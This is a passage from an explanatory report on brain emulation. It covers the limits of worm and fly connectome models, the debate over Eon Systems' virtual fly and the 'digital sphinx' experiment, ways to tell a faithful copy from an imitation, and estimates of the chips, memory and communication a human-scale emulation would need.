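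But these results call for caution. The estimated dimensionality rises as researchers record more neurons, and the mouse figure is an extrapolation. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks were also the same kind of network as their teacher networks, whereas nobody knows exactly which equations a real neuron follows. A model with the wrong equations could match the activity of every recorded neuron and still get the mechanism wrong.

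### Why the worm still has no faithful emulation

Scientists have had the worm's wiring map since 1986, and an ordinary computer can run a model of its 300 or so neurons. Nobody has yet built a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011 and aims to simulate the animal from its ion channels to its moving body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its worm can crawl, but its neurons send signals to the body without getting any back, and it can't yet follow a chemical trail or learn. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added feedback from the body. It models 136 neurons in detail, and its worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Its creators checked their neuron models against electrical recordings from only five cells and based the rest on those five. They adjusted the synapses until the network's activity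 resembled recordings from real worms. As with Lappalainen's 50 models, other synapse values might have fitted equally well.

The original map lacked much of what a model needs. Many worm neurons pass on graded signals rather than spikes, and the size of those signals depends on properties that researchers have measured in only a few cells. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, so a model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity may not match either.

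For a long time, researchers also couldn't watch enough neurons at once. They now do this mainly with calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron. One of the larger worm datasets covers about 150 neurons in the head, roughly half the worm's total, with 1.7 images a second for 16 minutes per animal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing single cells. Larval zebrafish come closest, at about 80%. Calcium signals are too slow to show individual spikes in many neurons. Voltage-sensitive proteins are faster but give weaker signals.

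More recordings would help, but possibly not enough. One group trained artificial neural networks on the activity of 284 worms and could predict a worm's activity for up to about 20 seconds. They would need recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms to extend this to around two minutes.

Stimulating neurons can reveal causes that recording alone can't. Suppose that neuron B always becomes active just after neuron A. A might be activating B, or a third neuron might be activating both. Researchers can find out by switching A on with light and seeing whether B responds. A 2023 study did this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head and found that signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because some bypassed synapses. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, which can carry such signals, and researchers have matched them with receptors in 461 combinations. As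 of 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

Another group has proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* makes a similar proposal for the fly, to produce an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences each of the others. A brain of 140,000 neurons has about 20 billion possible connections, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of them, roughly 2 million, have any synapses.

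This shortcut assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which is often false in the worm. The assumption may hold better in flies, since worms rely unusually heavily on signals outside synapses, but the Usnea result suggests that flies have exceptions too.

Physical limits make it unlikely that anyone will soon record every neuron in a mammal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest using small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, then applying those rules to larger maps. Early work in mouse cortex offers some support. Researchers measured the strength of synapses electrically, imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. A good map could therefore help modellers set the strength of connections as well as count them. Nobody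 has shown that rules from a worm or a fly would carry over to a human brain.

### What is missing, from milliseconds to years

Shiu's equations cover the brain's fastest events, in which a signal arrives and a neuron fires within milliseconds. Even on this timescale, they leave out gap junctions, differences in receptor speed, and the shapes of neurons, which affect how signals combine in the dendrites.

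Synapses change with use over milliseconds to seconds. A synapse that has just fired repeatedly may run low on transmitter, so each new spike has less effect. If every spike used half the remaining supply, the third signal in a rapid burst would be a quarter as strong as the first. Other synapses become temporarily stronger. Standard equations describe both effects well, but researchers have to measure how strongly each kind of synapse shows them.

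Long-term plasticity lasts for hours, days or longer. In a common model, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires up to a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. In real synapses, the result also depends on how often the neurons fire and on calcium inside the cell. Long-term plasticity is slow to study because the changes unfold over hours or days and involve long chains of chemical reactions.

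To capture the growth of new synapses, a model would need a rule for adding connections that aren't in the map. The map can narrow down where these could form because it shows which neurons touch. Two worms share most of these contacts but differ in which ones have synapses.

Neuromodulators work on several timescales at once. In worms, neuropeptides can act within seconds or over hours. Hunger changes how a fly's sugar-sensing neurons respond, and thirst does the same for its water-sensing neurons, but Shiu's model includes neither effect. It treats neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, about 7% of the total, as ordinary excitatory cells. Researchers have fluorescent sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators that exist. Hormones also reach the brain from the rest of the body, so a model of the brain alone would need them supplied as inputs.

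Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) argue in *Connectomes* that models will also need to include glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Astrocytes, one kind of glia, regulate both the signals at synapses and the plasticity of those synapses.

The lack of long-term plasticity has the clearest effect on behaviour. In Shiu's model, only v and g change as the simulation runs, and both return almost to their starting values within about a tenth of a second after the neurons stop firing. The connection strengths w never change, so even a thousand tastes of sugar have no lasting effect on the model. Real flies learn from experience. For example, a male remembers being rejected by a female, and this affects his later courtship, whereas a model with fixed synapses would keep courting in the same way.

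A network with fixed synapses can hold some information, but only while its activity continues. Flies, for example, track which way they are facing with a ring of neurons, where the position of a patch of activity represents the direction. A model much like Shiu's has reproduced this. A human copy with fixed synapses might keep its old memories, which depend on existing connections, and be able to follow a sentence to its end, but it would not remember the conversation the next day.

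Adding a standard learning rule would not necessarily solve the problem. A connectome shows the result of years of learning but not the rule that produced it. The simplest rules strengthen synapses without limit unless something stabilises them. If the rule were slightly wrong, each new experience could damage the connections that held the person's memories, and the copy would become less like them the longer it ran.

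### Data or hardware

Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, conclude that a lack of data limits today's models more than a lack of computing power does. A single modern graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system. But very few datasets contain both the wiring and the activity of the same animal, and those that do often lack information about the molecules at each synapse. The worm is strong evidence for their view, since faster computers would not have provided the missing measurements.

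Results from Lappalainen and from Beiran and Litwin-Kumar suggest that the data shortage may be less severe than it looks. If a known task or a modest number of recordings can replace millions of measurements, researchers could predict much of a circuit's activity without measuring every cell. But neither result covers learning or neuromodulators, where data are scarcest.

Hardware could still become the main obstacle for larger brains. Zanichelli and colleagues assume fairly simple neurons when they estimate the computing power needed to emulate a human brain, and they leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glia. If a faithful copy had to simulate the chemistry inside every cell, even perfect data might not be enough, because no existing computer could run the model.

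## Giving the model a body and testing whether it is a faithful copy

Shiu and colleagues could see which neurons their model switched on, but not what a fly with that brain would do next. A fly's movements change what it senses, which in turn changes how it moves. To reproduce this loop, engineers have to connect the brain model to a real or simulated body, a step called embodiment. Zanichelli and colleagues treat embodiment partly as a test, because differences between the model's behaviour and the animal's point to gaps in the model. In March 2026 Eon Systems released a virtual fly that behaved convincingly, and neuroscientists argued about whether its behaviour showed anything about its brain.

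### Inside the Eon fly

In Eon Systems' video, a virtual fly follows a taste trail towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) describes the loop that produces this behaviour.

The program activates selected sensory neurons in response to events in the virtual world. It switches on sugar-sensing neurons when a leg or the proboscis touches sugar, and touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae when dust builds up. Shiu's brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads a few output neurons. Most of these are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, another sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming. MN9, the motor neuron from Shiu's feeding tests, triggers eating. Separate programs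 called controllers turn these signals into joint movements, and a physics simulator moves the body for 15 milliseconds. The fly's new position determines what it senses next, and the loop repeats.

The 15-millisecond step is long for this brain model. A signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, so it could cross eight synapses in a row before the body responded. An output neuron firing 100 times a second would produce only one or two spikes per step, which is little information for deciding how sharply to turn. Eon accepts that the step may be too long for some behaviours.

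The fly also has simulated eyes. Lappalainen's model predicts how neurons in the visual system would respond, and the program copies this activity into the brain model. Eon calls the activity somewhat "decorative", because it currently has little influence on what the fly does.

| Part of the system | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections and synapse counts | Map of one female fly's brain |
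| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | Software predictions from images |
| How neurons fire | The same simple rule for every neuron |
| Which sensory neurons to activate | Published experiments on flies |
| How strongly to activate them | Chosen by the engineers |
| How much each output neuron affects movement | Chosen by the engineers |
| Leg movements | Controllers prepared in advance |
| Body | X-ray scan of a different fly |

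The fly's wiring therefore helps determine when the virtual fly turns, grooms or eats, but not how it moves its legs. In a living fly, circuits in the nerve cord control much of this movement, and Eon's model has no nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* found that motor neurons respond mainly to sensory neurons in the same part of the body, forming local feedback loops that the Eon fly lacks.

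Eon also simplifies the brain's commands. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon reads only a handful, which it compares to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Yang, Brezovec and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained descending control of steering in walking Drosophila*, found that the real signals are more specific. One type of descending neuron lengthens the strides on the outside of a turn, while another shortens those on the inside.

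Eon lists most of these limits itself. It also says that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and that the virtual fly can't yet flee from a threat, although the brain model does activate escape neurons when run without a body.

### Who taught the fly to walk

Accounts of the controllers differ. Eon says it slightly modified existing ones trained by imitation learning, which means adjusting a program until its movements match those of real flies. It also says its engineers chose by hand how the brain's output neurons would affect the controllers. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports instead that Eon joined the parts together using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. Here the reward would be for walking like a fly.

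Eon's simulated body comes from NeuroMechFly, a simulator built at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. NeLy-EPFL's *Simulating embodied sensorimotor control with NeuroMechFly v2* lists rule-based controllers, preprogrammed steps and a navigation system trained by reinforcement learning. *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg et al., 2025) describes NeuroMechFly's basic walking controller as designed by hand, with a trained controller above it. This documentation doesn't show which parts Eon used, and Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to check.

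If the engineers prepared only the leg movements in advance, researchers can still test whether the brain model chooses the right action. If the engineers also trained the link between brain and body, that link could compensate for a completely wrong brain model.

### The claim of an upload

On 8 March 2026, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross had already announced, in a text reprinted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, that the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy.

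Both figures appear to come from Shiu's 2024 experiments, which did not simulate a body. The first covers all the predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, and the second covers only their test of 106 neuron types. Neither measures how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

Andregg also cautioned that the fly could not form long-term memories, and that Eon could not trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body that belonged to the brain. In a technical account two days later, Eon described the fly as a platform for research and demonstration, and said the work did not prove that wiring alone could reproduce everything a fly does.

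The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body could hide errors in the brain. The foundation is a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, so it shares Eon's long-term goal. A controller that keeps the fly balanced and in step can turn a badly timed signal into a normal stride. The virtual world is also so simple that there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A short program with rules such as "if there is dust, groom" might produce much the same video.

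Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, telling the same outlet that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Defenders of the announcement reply that uploading comes in degrees and that this was a partial upload. But by that definition, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so is almost any model that uses real wiring. The Eon fly's brain, visual system and body also come from different sources, so it is not a copy of any one animal.

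Turaga's point is convincing for walking, because the controllers supply the steps, but it is weaker for feeding. Sugar almost never activated MN9 strongly in Shiu's shuffled models, so a random network would be unlikely to make the fly start eating when it touched sugar, unless the engineers rebuilt the link to suit that network. The wiring does connect some sensations to appropriate actions, but Shiu had shown this before the model had a body.

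### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that convincing movement proves little. Their paper, *The digital sphinx* (2026), describes a model that combines a worm's nervous system with a fly's body. The team began the project before Eon's announcement and released it about two weeks afterwards.

Brunton and colleagues' worm network had 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on synapse counts. The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. The researchers fed these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, ignoring what each neuron normally detects. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs. Deep reinforcement learning adjusted only this artificial network until the legs moved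 like those of real flies, while the worm's connections stayed fixed.

The virtual fly walked with lifelike joint angles and coordination between its legs, even though a worm has no legs and has fewer neurons in total than a fly uses as motor neurons for its legs. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce behaviour faithfully without reproducing the biology faithfully. They think the worm network only supplied varied activity, from which the trained network could extract a useful pattern, and that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

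They did not test that last claim. A reviewer for eLife, which published the paper with its reviews, asked them to repeat the experiment with a random network, a shuffled worm connectome or some other simple system. Other reviewers pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the trained network might have used a real rhythm-producing circuit to drive the legs, in which case the walking would depend partly on the worm's biology. But the rhythm in the recordings could also have come from the legs, which sent rhythmic signals into the worm network. Removing the worm network and connecting the sensors directly to the trained network would help settle this. eLife lists the paper as not revised, so these controls are still missing.

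The main conclusion holds without them, because one realistic walk from an absurd brain is enough to show that realistic walking doesn't prove that the brain is a faithful copy. The experiment applies less directly to Eon's fly because, according to Eon, the engineers set the link between brain and body by hand instead of training it.

Brunton's own team has simulated the wiring of the fly's nerve cord, so her criticism is not of connectome models in general. The team stimulated the simulated descending neurons one at a time. The Transmitter's *Long sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that some of them made the motor neurons fire rhythmically without any training. DNg100, already known to drive forward walking, produced the strongest rhythm. The team had to guess many of the neurons' properties, but most of the plausible guesses gave similar results. The fly's own wiring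 produced the rhythm in this simulation, whereas Eon uses controllers for that part of walking.

### A worm's brain in a worm's body

BAAIWorm, the 2024 worm model with feedback from the body, avoids the sphinx's absurd pairing by giving a worm's neurons a worm's body. Zanichelli and colleagues describe its 136 neurons as chains of compartments, each less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. Its body has 96 muscles and is built from 3,341 tetrahedra, which bend as the worm pushes against simulated water. As the body moves, the worm senses a new concentration of the chemical it is following, and its neurons respond. The whole simulation runs at 30 frames a second.

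Its creators compared the network with a living worm by measuring the correlation between the activity of each pair of neurons, which runs from −1 for neurons that always move in opposite directions to 1 for neurons that always move together. The average squared difference between the model's correlations and the worm's was 0.076, so a typical error was the square root of that, about 0.28. The match is moderate, and the test was lenient because the creators had already adjusted the model's synapses to reproduce recorded activity.

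They also removed the model's synapses or gap junctions and found that it no longer moved forward properly. This shows that the virtual worm's movement depends on its network. Eon's video alone can't establish that kind of dependence. To test whether a real worm's movement depends on its network in the same way, researchers would have to disable the same neurons in both and compare the results.

### Telling a copy from an imitation

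A reviewer of the sphinx paper asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not known from the start. The field has no agreed answer. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main problems, and the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) says that no working model of any brain has been validated, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

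One approach is to inspect how the model is built. The website of the State of Brain Emulation Report sets out five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model needs to count as an emulation instead of a simulation. The Eon fly and BAAIWorm each meet some of them:

| Requirement | Eon fly | BAAIWorm |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all neurons | Yes, or just short | No, 136 of about 300 |
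| Accurate map of synapses | Partly, as many connections lack an identified partner | Partly, with synapse properties fitted to recordings |
| Different cell types | Barely, only excitatory and inhibitory | Partly, based on recordings from five cells |
| Neurons at least as detailed as single points | Yes | Yes, with many compartments |
| Timing as fine as a spike | Yes | Yes, though most worm neurons don't spike |

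Whether the fly model meets the first requirement depends on which version of the model and which threshold are used. Shiu's 2024 model had 127,400 neurons, about 91% of those in the fly's brain. That passes the 90% threshold in the full report but fails the 95% threshold on the report's website. Eon now gives a figure of about 140,000 neurons, which would pass both.

These requirements set a low bar. They leave out learning and neuromodulators, two of the largest gaps in Eon's fly, although the report grades models on both separately. Shiu also co-wrote the report and owns shares in Eon, as the website discloses. More importantly, a model can meet the requirements without being faithful, so researchers also have to compare it with a living brain.

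Researchers can test a model by having it predict held-out activity, meaning recordings they did not use to build it. The group that predicted worm activity for up to 20 seconds trained its networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second. But those networks contained none of the worm's wiring. A program can forecast a brain's activity without working as the brain does, just as someone can forecast tides from old tide tables without knowing about the moon.

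Silencing or stimulating a neuron is a harder test, because it can put the brain into a state that appears in none of the recordings. A program that has learned only the usual patterns may have little basis for predicting the response, whereas a model with the right causes should still predict it correctly. The 2023 study that stimulated neurons in the worm's head supplies some of the data for this test. A modeller could repeat those stimulations in a virtual worm and count how many responses match.

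Scrambled-wiring controls show whether a model that passes a test needed the animal's real wiring to do so. The type of scrambling matters because a completely random network differs from a brain in many ways at once, such as having few highly connected neurons. A stricter control changes which neurons connect to each other but leaves each neuron with the same number of connections.

In one comparison based on Lappalainen's visual model, the fly's wiring at first seemed to beat a random network on early training error and level of activity. The advantage in error disappeared when both networks began training from the same random values, and the advantage in activity disappeared under the stricter scrambling. Another group trained a network with the fly's wiring to control a simulated fly's body, compared it with random and rewired networks, and concluded that the real wiring helped. So wiring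 may matter more for some tasks than others, and modellers need these controls to tell which.

### A test for the fly's grooming circuit

The fly's grooming circuit shows how these methods could work together. It is a fairer test than feeding because Shiu and colleagues tuned their model on the response to sugar. They found that the touch-sensitive JO-F neurons barely activate a grooming neuron. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the effect, but the team did not test this explanation in flies.

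Researchers could test this explanation in three steps:

1. In the model, silence the three inhibitory neurons, switch on JO-F and record how strongly the grooming neuron fires. If the explanation is right, it should now respond much more.
2. Do the same in living flies, using light to control the neurons, and compare the response with the prediction.
3. Repeat the first step in 100 scrambled versions of the model, with each neuron keeping its number of connections. Count how many show the same pattern, a weak response before silencing and a strong one after.

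Suppose the grooming neuron responds strongly in the flies and none of the 100 scrambled models shows the pattern. The true rate among scrambled models would then probably be below 3%, so the model's success would be hard to attribute to chance. It would be good evidence that this part of the model produces grooming by the same mechanism as the fly. If the neuron did not respond in the flies, the model would have been producing the right behavior by the wrong mechanism. A program with the rule "if there is dust, groom" could pass for a fly on video, but it could not predict the result because it has no inhibitory neurons to silence.

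Success would show only that one small circuit had been copied faithfully, so researchers would need many such tests across the brain. They would also have to vary the animal's condition, such as how hungry it is. The Eon fly would fail any comparison between hungry and well-fed flies.

Carboncopies proposes practising reconstruction on artificial brains. In its planned Brain Emulation Challenge, it would generate a synthetic brain whose rules are all known, give researchers the kind of data a real scan would produce, and check their reconstruction against the original. This would help answer the reviewer's question, because the comparison would easily expose a meaningless reconstruction. However, a method could succeed on synthetic brains and still fail on real ones if the designers had left out something that matters, such as neuropeptides.

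A copy of one individual must also keep what that individual learned. Researchers could test this by teaching a fly to avoid a smell, mapping its brain, and checking whether the model avoids the smell too, while a model of an untrained fly does not. Nobody has done this. The Carboncopies Foundation and the Brain Preservation Foundation offer a $100,000 prize for a related task, reading a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. The prize was still unclaimed at the end of 2025.

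## The computing power needed to run a human brain

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate one range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations (additions or multiplications) a second. Most of that range reflects uncertainty about how much detail a copy needs. At a given level of detail, storing the synapses, reading them or sending spikes between chips is often harder than the arithmetic.

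### From synapses to chips

Most of the work in a brain simulation goes into the synapses, so the basic estimate multiplies four numbers:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × updates per second × operations per update

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two reference cases. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, like Shiu's fly model, and synapses whose signals rise and then fade. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments, so that signals can combine in the dendrites, and uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how currents through ion channels produce a spike. Its synapses also become temporarily weaker or stronger with use.

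In the more complex case, 86 billion neurons have about 2,000 synapses each, or roughly 170 trillion in all. The program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, and each update takes about 8 operations:

86 × 10^9 × 2,000 × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second

The neurons themselves need only about 3 × 10^17, or 2% of the total, so simplifying them saves little. Schons, writing in Asimov Press, puts a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons at about 10^19, nearly the same as the total here. The number of synapses matters more, and estimates of it range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which would put the total between 8 × 10^18 and 8 × 10^19.

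An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform 67 trillion general-purpose operations a second:

1.4 × 10^19 ÷ (67 × 10^12) ≈ 209,000 chips

Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic. They compare the demand with Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, which has a theoretical peak of over 10^20 operations a second. But that peak relies on special circuits for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which is most of what AI models do. Brain connections are sparse, so a simulation would mainly use the general-purpose circuits, which are about 15 times slower. Schons's estimate of 20,000 processors has a similar weakness, because each processor would have to perform 500 trillion useful operations a second.

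These figures also cover only running the model. Fitting its unknown values to experimental data would take more computing, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated the computing power for several levels of detail. Dividing by the speed of an H100 shows how quickly the demand grows:

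| What the model tracks | Operations per second | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 15,000 |
| Electrical currents throughout each neuron | 10^22 | 150 million |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each neuron | 10^25 | 150 billion |
| Locations of protein complexes in each neuron | 10^30 | 15 quadrillion |

Each step down the table adds more quantities to calculate, and fast processes need more frequent updates. Most experts at the 2007 workshop favoured the range from the second row to the fourth, which spans a factor of ten million. The 2025 reference cases are near the low end of that range. If their neurons had 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would need about 3 × 10^19 operations a second, twice the total for the whole emulation with five.

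A much lower figure often comes up in discussions of AI. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. One of his methods starts from the number of spikes that reach synapses, between 10^13 and 10^15 a second, and allows 1 to 100 operations for each.

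Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it takes to match the brain's abilities, not to copy its parts. A pocket calculator, for example, can match a person at multiplication without modelling neurons. The estimate is therefore relevant to how much hardware strong AI might need, but it doesn't suggest that an emulation could run on 15 chips.

### Storing and reading the synapses

A simulation has to keep the current state of every synapse in memory close to the processors. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Long-term plasticity, which the reference cases leave out, would need extra variables that could bring the total to about 5 petabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 3 to 5 petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips.

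Data from a real simulator lead to a similar estimate. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, fitted about 2.5 billion synapses onto each processor with 64 gigabytes of memory. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would need 67,000 of those processors, which together have as much memory as about 54,000 H100s.

An informal estimate from 2026 is lower, at 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. An AI model largely wrote the appendices with the detailed calculations, so they need careful checking. The calculations start from about 5 petabytes of memory and reduce this in two ways. Storing most values at half the usual precision brings the total to about 3.5 petabytes, or 44,000 chips, which the estimate rounds down to 40,000. If the learning variables need full precision, the total is 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips.

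The lower end of the range depends on deleting the weakest synapses, which shrinks the total to 2 petabytes or even 1. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still behave correctly without them. Deleting them would be especially risky when copying a particular person, since some of what the person had learned might depend on them. If they are kept, 40,000 to 60,000 chips is a more reasonable range.

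Reading the synapses can be harder than storing them. A program that updates all 170 trillion synapses every tenth of a millisecond must read 27 million terabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so this would take 9 million chips, over 40 times as many as the arithmetic requires. Even if better programming cut the reading tenfold, the program would still need 900,000 chips.

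Most of those updates accomplish very little. Neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so most of the time a synapse's signal is just fading. An event-driven program leaves a synapse alone until a spike arrives, then calculates all the fading at once. If the signal x fades with time constant τ, its value after time t is

x(t) = x(0) × e^(−t/τ)

One use of this formula replaces thousands of small updates. If each synapse receives one spike a second and each spike takes 100 operations, the synapses need 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second, 1/800 of the earlier figure. The neurons still need 3 × 10^17 because the variables in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations change continuously, so the total falls by a factor of about 44.

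| Task | H100s if every synapse updates at every step | H100s if synapses update only when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 4,700 |
| Reading synapses | 9 million | 12,000 to 36,000 |
| Storing synapses | 37,500 to 62,500 | 37,500 to 62,500 |

The second column allows for chips reading scattered data at only 10 to 30% of their full speed. The amount of storage needed then determines the size of the machine. The saving would be smaller if neurons fired more often, and software for event-driven simulation on AI chips is still at an early stage.

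Faster processors won't solve these problems by themselves. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that works out to a 59,000-fold gain for processing, but only 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for connections.

### Sending spikes between chips

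A neuron's targets may be spread across thousands of chips, so the machine has to send huge numbers of tiny messages. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average message size of 357 bytes in a human-scale simulation. Network links usually work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so sending the messages one at a time would waste most of their capacity.

Feng and colleagues' program bundles messages that are going the same way. It also uses the time a real spike takes to travel along an axon. The average delay in their model was 76 simulation steps, which often gives the computer time to deliver a spike while it does other work. The program ran 59% to 262% faster than a version using standard communication methods.

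Communication also limits how fast an emulation could think. To keep pace with a living brain, the machine must finish each step within 100 microseconds. To run 100 times faster, it would have to finish each step within 1 microsecond. On the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop across the network. Messages for long axons can take more than one step to arrive, but the shortest delays in the model last only one step.

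Arithmetic also limits speed. In the more complex reference case, 40,000 H100s would need about 11 microseconds per step just to update the neurons, so they couldn't exceed nine times human speed even if messages were instant. Adding chips would speed up the arithmetic but wouldn't reduce the time a message takes to arrive. With current hardware, an emulation at this level of detail might run a few times faster than a person, but not hundreds of times faster.

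### The largest simulations so far

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, Japan (2021) | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Single point | 578 times slower than life |
| Human brain, Fudan University (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Single point | 65 to 119 times slower |
| Mouse cortex, US and Japan (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | About 32 times slower |
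| Human brain, Shenzhen (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Single point | Not reported |

The Fudan team describes its model in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, final version 2024). The model ran on 14,012 graphics processors and covered about five minutes of brain activity, which would take ten hours at 1/120 of real speed. Schons says it ran slowly mainly because the processors spent much of their time waiting for messages. The processors had 16 gigabytes of memory each, which works out to less than 5 bytes per synapse, and Golosio and colleagues note that the model doesn't store information about individual synapses.

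The mouse simulation has far fewer neurons but models each one in more detail. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), one of the institutions involved, says the simulation covers 86 connected regions of the cortex. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and took 32 seconds to compute each second of activity, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

The mouse run gives a rough idea of how much computing power detailed neurons would need at human scale. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 operations a second for the run. Multiplying that by the 32 seconds it took to simulate each second of activity, then dividing by its 9 million neurons, gives about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron for each simulated second. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10^21 operations a second to run in real time, or over 30 million H100s.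 The true figure could be lower, because many human neurons are small and would need fewer compartments. Still, this estimate is over 100 times the more complex reference case and approaches the roadmap's 10^22 for models of this kind.

Feng and colleagues ran the largest of these simulations on LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that led the June 2026 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Maruccia (2026) reports in *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* that LineShine reached about 80% of its theoretical peak on the standard benchmark. The brain simulation reached about 1% of the peak of the processors it used, mostly because moving data takes far longer than doing the arithmetic.

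### Why a simulation of this size is not an emulation

None of the human-scale simulations uses a map of a human brain's synapses, because no such map exists. The Fudan team inferred its simulation's wiring from scans of one author's brain. The scans measured blocks of tissue 3 millimetres wide, each holding nearly 2 million neurons on average.

The Shenzhen model is coarser in places. It divides the cortex into 18,432 blocks of about 870,000 neurons each, and the rest of the brain into 1,536 blocks of about 46 million each. Scans provide an estimate of how strongly each pair of blocks is connected, which gives at most 400 million numbers to describe 100 trillion synapses, or one for every 250,000. The program draws the individual connections at random within the limits set by these estimates.

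This randomness also helps the model fit into memory. The program stores the settings for its random number generator instead of each synapse, and recreates the same synapses whenever a neuron fires. In a test on part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method wouldn't work for a real connectome, which can't be regenerated from a few settings, or for synapses that change with learning. Simulating an actual person's wiring would therefore need much more memory than the Shenzhen model did, even with the same number of neurons and synapses.

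Random wiring is probably a serious defect, since shuffling the connection strengths in Shiu's fly model almost eliminated its response to sugar. The human models do reproduce some large-scale features of brain activity. After fitting, the Fudan model's activity correlated with brain scans across the cortex at 0.75. The team also trained it to predict how people rated emotional pictures, and its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.655. But each point in a brain scan combines the activity of a huge number of neurons, so many different wirings could produce the same result. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the output of simulations like theirs doesn't yet match brain scans well.

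A simulator that stores every synapse separately would be more useful for emulation, because engineers could load a measured map into it. Golosio and colleagues have run a simulator of this kind on up to 1,024 processors. They calculate that JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team at the Jülich Research Centre plans to run simulations of this size on JUPITER. Speed would remain a problem. On 32 older processors, the Golosio group's model of the visual areas of a monkey's cortex, with only 4 million neurons, ran about 15 times slower than real time.

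## When a human emulation might exist, compared with strong AI

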